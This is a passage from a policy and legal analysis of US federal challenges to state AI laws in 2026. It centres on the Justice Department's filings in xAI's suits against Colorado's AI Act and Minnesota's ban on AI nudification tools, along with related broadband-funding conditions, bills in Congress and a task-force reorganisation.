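A statement of interest is the department's easiest option because a federal statute lets it appear in any court "to attend to" an interest of the United States. In August 2026 it filed one supporting xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law on AI-altered nude images, but took no position on whether the judge should block the law, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* (2026). The department compared the state law with narrower federal statutes on the same harms. The judge can ignore such a filing, and if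 the company settles, the department has no case of its own to continue.

A company also makes a better plaintiff than the government under *Pike*. xAI can present its own engineers' testimony and financial records, whereas the government would have to collect that evidence from others.

### How far the lawyers disagree

Critics and defenders of preemption agree more than their rhetoric suggests. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the policy group TechFreedom, wants federal rules to replace the patchwork of state laws. But in a June 2026 commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, which publishes legal arguments for free enterprise, he wrote that only Congress has the authority for broad preemption and that lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time. R Street's comment likewise leaves the main decision to Congress.

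Commentators disagree mostly about how much the government can achieve before Congress acts. Bullock expected the frontier laws and Colorado's act to survive a commerce challenge, and he thought the Task Force would have "slim pickings" on preemption because companies had not brought such claims themselves. His preemption prediction has held up fairly well. xAI has since sued California and Colorado without claiming preemption. It did raise interstate commerce in Colorado, so at least one company's lawyers thought that argument was worth making.

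Jung was more optimistic about litigation. He described the Colorado case as the Task Force's first legal victory and wrote that the court had "fully blocked enforcement". But Colorado's attorney general had agreed to the pause in enforcement, and no judge had decided whether the act was valid.

Ropes & Gray took a position between them. It thought laws that don't favor local developers were less vulnerable to interstate commerce claims, but called the outcome on preemption uncertain. A law firm has good reason to be cautious, since a client that stopped complying on its advice could face penalties.

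Some supporters of preemption have begun looking for a new doctrine. The Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* proposes that courts strike down laws that structurally obstruct commerce between states, even where the dormant Commerce Clause no longer reaches them after *Ross*. It relies on *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925), in which Washington State had refused to let a bus operator run a route to Oregon because existing services were adequate. New York's registration rule is the closest match among the AI laws, since a large developer may not operate a frontier model there until it has registered and paid its share of the costs. But the developer only has to meet those requirements, while the operator in *Buck* could not get a permit at all.

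### The most and least exposed laws

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the most vulnerable to an interstate commerce challenge because they regulate companies before a model reaches anyone in the state. SB 53 also lacks a territorial limit, and New York has added registration and fees. Both laws would probably still survive. Colorado's 2024 act was the next most vulnerable because of its definition of a consumer, and its replacement imposes fewer duties that a challenger could cite as burdens. Illinois's HB 4875 is also at some risk, since an AI-generated likeness can spread online far beyond the state. The hiring laws in Illinois and New York City are the safest because they mostly concern local jobs, which an employer can easily treat separately.

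Existing federal law provides little basis for preempting any of these laws. HB 4875 may be the most vulnerable, because the Copyright Act expressly preempts some state claims over creative works and companies have used it as a defense in lawsuits over a person's likeness. Illinois's HB 3773 could conflict with Title VII if the state's enforcement made employers choose workers by race. New York City's Local Law 144 is safer because an employer can comply by auditing its tool and publishing the results, without changing whom it hires. The Texas act is probably the safest of the discrimination laws, since it prohibits only intentional discrimination that is already unlawful.

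The frontier laws face little risk from the FCC or the FTC, but they face the most risk from a new federal statute. The three-year bar in Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill would block many of the duties that SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose. The hiring laws would stay in force because the bill does not preempt state rules on how people deploy and use AI. California's AB 2013 would be a harder case because it applies when a company offers a system to Californians but requires the company to disclose how it trained the system.

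## What the federal government has challenged so far

By early December 2026, the Justice Department was known to have gone to court over two state AI laws. In April it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act, the law that commentators had most expected it to target. In August it filed a brief in xAI's lawsuit against a Minnesota law that none of them had named. No judge had struck down the law in either case, and the department was not known to have filed its own lawsuit against a state over an AI law.

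| Law | Commentators who mentioned it | Known federal court filing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | 16 of 16 | Intervention, April 24 | Replaced by the state; xAI's case on hold |
| California's SB 53 | 5 | None | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 4 | None | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| California's AB 2013 | 3 | None | In force; xAI has appealed |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | 3 | None | In force |
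| Illinois's HB 3773 | 2 | None | In force |
| Minnesota's HF 1606 | 0 | Statement of interest, August 18 | In force |

### The missing Commerce list

Some websites report that the Commerce Department did publish its evaluation of state AI laws. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026*, for example, gives the date as March 11 and lists Colorado's act and SB 53 among the laws Commerce found onerous.

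This is almost certainly wrong. In April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported that Commerce had neither completed nor announced the evaluation, and Commerce did not respond to its questions. Cooper and colleagues knew of no public list on April 29. Andy Jung, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, said on June 22 that Commerce still had not published one. The wiki probably mistook the deadline for a publication date. The two laws it names first are the ones lawyers had been predicting for months.

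Jung's commentary is the latest dated confirmation, so Commerce may have published something since, but there is no sign that it did. News reports on the August brief in Minnesota describe the Justice Department citing Trump's executive orders but mention no finding by Commerce. Commerce may also have given the Task Force its views privately.

A White House official told Axios in April to expect more progress in the coming weeks and months. Without a list of targets, companies and state legislators had to infer them from just two court filings by the administration.

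### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Nudification tools use AI to turn an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude. Minnesota's HF 1606, which became law on May 7, 2026, and took effect on August 1, bans companies from offering them. Legislators voted 197 to 1 for the ban (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026).

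Minnesota's nudification ban prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting users nudify or sexually alter images with AI. It does not apply to the users themselves. Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* puts the maximum penalty at $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

xAI had an obvious interest in the law. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days after xAI launched an image-editing feature, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children. xAI says that its policies forbid sexualized images of real people without their consent, and that it has sued users who got around its safeguards.

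The company sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27, arguing that HF 1606 violates the First Amendment. It also objected to the law's strict liability, which makes the company liable for any prohibited image a user creates, whether or not it knew about the image or tried to prevent it.

Judge Donovan Frank refused to issue an emergency order on July 31 and heard arguments on a preliminary injunction on August 19. xAI's lawyer, Robert Dunn, told him that the law has no exceptions for consent, art or parody, so Minnesota could punish xAI for letting a user nudify a photo of himself. Dunn suggested that legislators could fix the law by focusing it on consent and distribution, or by protecting platforms that act in good faith.

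Janine Kimble, arguing for the state, replied that a company's terms of service help only after the harm is done. Someone has to see the image, report it and find it, and a court has to have jurisdiction over the user.

### What the department argued and did not ask for

The Justice Department filed its statement of interest on August 18, the day before the hearing. According to The Next Web, the department agreed with Minnesota's aim of fighting sexual abuse imagery but objected to how legislators had written the law.

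The department mostly compared HF 1606 with federal law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in 2025, gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after someone reports that it was published without consent. The department pointed out that federal law requires a person to act knowingly, exempts matters of public concern, and covers images of adults only when they have not consented. HF 1606 has none of these limits. Its definition of an "intimate part" includes the inner thigh and the breast, so the department thought the law could cover an AI-generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool.

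The department also made a policy argument, warning states against "excessive measures that hinder American national and economic security".

The federal government did not ask Frank to block the law. But in Colorado it had asked for both a declaration and an injunction, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026).

The comparison does not show that federal law preempts HF 1606, because a platform can comply with both by removing reported images within 48 hours and stopping its users from making them.

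The comparison is more useful for xAI's free-speech claim, because a judge applying strict scrutiny would ask whether Minnesota could have protected people with a narrower law, and Congress has already written some narrower ones. The swimming-pool example also helps that claim by showing that the law may cover harmless pictures. But a few such cases would not necessarily invalidate the whole law, because courts can often block the unconstitutional applications and leave the rest in force.

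### The ruling of September 4

Frank denied the injunction. He wrote that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State", and that xAI did not dispute Minnesota's interest in stopping such images. He also thought that a company facing irreparable harm would have sued sooner than xAI did, which was 81 days after the law was enacted and five days before it took effect.

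Judge Frank did not settle the constitutional questions. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* quotes him calling them "complex" and reports that he will examine them fully as the case proceeds. The ruling is a defeat for xAI, but it does not reject the department's criticisms of the law. xAI gave notice that it would appeal to the Eighth Circuit, and the state had asked Frank to dismiss the lawsuit.

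xAI told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota to avoid fines. That may be bad for its business, but it is also evidence that an AI company can adjust its product for a single state. Defenders of state laws could use this evidence against the administration in other cases, to counter the argument that state rules on AI products inevitably become national ones.

### An unexpected target

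Nobody predicted this case, partly because the last predictions were made in early March and HF 1606 did not become law until May. Baker Botts came closest when it mentioned deepfake laws in general.

The choice was still surprising because the administration was criticizing a law that Minnesota defended partly as a way to stop child sexual abuse material. The White House had asked Congress to leave child-safety laws alone, and one of the order's stated aims was a national framework that ensures "children are protected", a phrase that Evans and Langworthy quoted approvingly in their February letter. However, the order's exemption for child safety does not restrict the Task Force.

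The department could answer that HF 1606 also covers images of adults, so it is not only a child-safety law. The department's main examples were adults who consent, adults who make images of themselves, and the man in the pool. A version limited to children would have been much more awkward to challenge.

HF 1606 also fits neither of the order's two categories. It does not require companies to publish or report anything, and the fake nudes it covers are not truthful outputs. The law fits better with an objection in the White House's March framework, which opposes states penalizing developers for what other people do with their models. HF 1606 does this by making developers strictly liable for images that users create.

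Both known federal filings support xAI, Elon Musk's company. This could reflect favoritism, but the department can file a statement of interest only in a case that already exists. A simpler explanation is that it prefers to join lawsuits and xAI has brought more cases against state AI laws than anyone else, challenging laws in California, Colorado and Minnesota.

The federal government has made no known filing in xAI's lawsuit over California's AB 2013, so a suit by the company evidently is not enough on its own to prompt federal involvement. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

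### The laws the department has left alone

SB 53 had been in force for eleven months by December, and no federal lawsuit against it had surfaced. There is less evidence about the RAISE Act and HB 3773. Reports on the federal campaign mention no suit, intervention or brief against either law, but they could miss a small filing, though not a lawsuit against California. The same is true of AB 2013, where a federal brief in the appeal remains possible.

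The department is willing to sue states. On December 3, the Department of Justice (2026) announced its second lawsuit against Illinois over in-state tuition for immigrants who are in the country illegally. It had also recently won a permanent injunction against California laws that restricted federal law enforcement operations. Both states have AI laws that commentators expected the department to challenge.

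The most likely explanation for the difference is that the department can rely on federal immigration statutes but has no comparable statutes for AI. Jung wrote that the department "faces greater challenges in cases it brings on its own" than in cases like Colorado's, where a company had already sued. Other possible explanations include the missing Commerce list and the hope that Congress would make lawsuits unnecessary.

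The Colorado case fits the strategy Klapper and colleagues had suggested, which was to use a few prominent cases to discourage other states. The Minnesota brief fits it less clearly, since the department did not ask for an injunction and the state won.

The RAISE Act, Colorado's replacement act, and Illinois's law on frontier models all take effect on January 1, 2027, and any of them could still give the department a new reason to sue.

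### Broadband money

Trump had also threatened to withhold leftover BEAD broadband money from states with onerous AI laws. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, was slow to explain which states would be ineligible.

Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick assured senators in February that states would keep and use the leftover funds. But by the summer it was still unclear how Commerce would enforce the condition on AI laws. NTIA's administrator, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee on June 30 that guidance would arrive "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

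In early September, NTIA announced that some of the remaining BEAD money would pay for a new round of bidding and that it would explain other permitted uses later, according to Neenan's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). The new round could bring service to places that earlier rounds missed, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). It is unclear whether NTIA attached any condition about AI laws.

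California is the natural test because it has more AI laws than any other state. In November it accepted its BEAD funding but disputed some of the federal conditions (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). The state wanted to keep enforcing its net neutrality rules, which make internet providers treat all traffic equally, and its rules requiring certain phone companies to serve anyone in their area. The dispute did not involve AI laws. The order's AI condition covers only the leftover BEAD funds, so California's acceptance does not show that its share of those funds is safe.

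No state is known to have lost broadband money because of an AI law. The threat may still have deterred legislators somewhat, as the hesitation in Missouri suggests. A vague condition can discourage cautious legislators more than a precise one because they can't tell which bills are safe, though this effect weakens the longer the condition goes unenforced.

### Bills in Congress

Jung thought in June that the administration had shifted its attention from the courts to Congress. The Minnesota brief, filed two months later, suggests that it had not given up on the courts. But a statute could do far more than any lawsuit, and members of Congress had proposed at least three routes to one in 2026:

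- Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft in March that would preempt state laws conflicting with its own provisions.
- Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, proposed the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would give a federal AI center a permanent legal basis and have it help agencies develop voluntary practices.
- Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June, with its three-year bar on state laws that specifically target model development.

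Jung argues that the Young and Cantwell bill would implicitly displace state laws by letting federal agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation. That seems doubtful, because voluntary practices bind no one and leave plenty of room for state rules.

The draft Great American AI Act, the leading bipartisan proposal, threatens SB 53 and the RAISE Act much more than it threatens laws like Minnesota's HF 1606. The draft leaves states free to regulate the "deployment, distribution, offering, or use" of AI products, and HF 1606 regulates what a company lets its users do. The Justice Department has therefore criticized a law that the draft would probably preserve.

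That draft met resistance almost immediately. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said the draft could not be the basis for productive dialogue, and its co-chair Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, denounced all efforts to preempt the states. Anthropic, which would gain from fewer state rules, argued that any preemption should be "construed narrowly", with doubts resolved in the states' favor.

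In September, however, 26 state attorneys general from both parties urged congressional leaders to regulate AI quickly while preserving the states' ability to oversee the industry, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). They cited recent incidents as evidence that unchecked AI development endangers the public. Ellison, who was still defending HF 1606 in court, added that a federal law must not preempt state laws and should let state attorneys general enforce it.

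None of the three proposals had become law by early December.

### New leaders and a larger task force

Pam Bondi was Attorney General when the department created the Task Force, but she left before it joined the Colorado case in April, so both known court filings came after she left office. Her successor, Todd Blanche, opposes new AI laws and has shown no sign of being friendlier to state regulation.

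An internal memo that Blanche wrote on October 13 provides for a new Super Intelligence Task Force to absorb the AI Litigation Task Force, according to *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites reporting by Nextgov. The department announced the new group on November 5 and said it would lead the department's work on AI crime, including fraud and misuse by foreign states and criminal gangs.

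(The name does not refer to machines that surpass humans. Trump ordered federal agencies in September to call AI "super intelligence", and the department told its staff to use the term in court filings when appropriate, as Goudsward (2026), in *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported. Anyone looking for the next federal challenge to a state AI law may need to search for "SI".)

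Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss lead the new group. Woodward signed the Minnesota statement, and his office came with the vice chair's post on the original Task Force, so the Minnesota filing has a firmer link to the Task Force than the Colorado one does.

The merger could still make challenging state laws a lower priority. Trump's order called for a group whose only job was to challenge state AI laws, but its lawyers now belong to one that also sets priorities for criminal cases and deals with the White House's Super Intelligence Force. The department has not said how many people the new group will have. More staff could make it easier to sue states, but prosecutions could just as easily take up the lawyers' time.

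The group's early work seems focused on prosecutions. On December 3 the department issued guidance on how prosecutors will judge companies' compliance programs for AI. In the announcement, which did not mention state laws, Weiss said companies should limit what AI agents are authorized to do, monitor them in real time and welcome independent testing. The guidance matters mostly to companies under investigation, so it is not a federal version of SB 53. Still, the same officials would seem somewhat inconsistent if they told a judge that California burdens developers by making them describe how they manage risks and use outside assessors.

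The midterm elections made a broad preemption statute less likely. Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January 2027, when any bill that has not passed expires. A compromise is still possible, since Trahan and Cantwell are both Democrats, but the new majority will probably want stronger federal duties in return for limiting the states, and Trump would have to sign whatever it passed.

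The election does not remove the Task Force's authority to sue, which comes from the President and the Attorney General. Democrats could call its leaders to testify or try to restrict its funding. With Congress less likely to help, the administration has more reason to sue, but the election has not strengthened its legal arguments.
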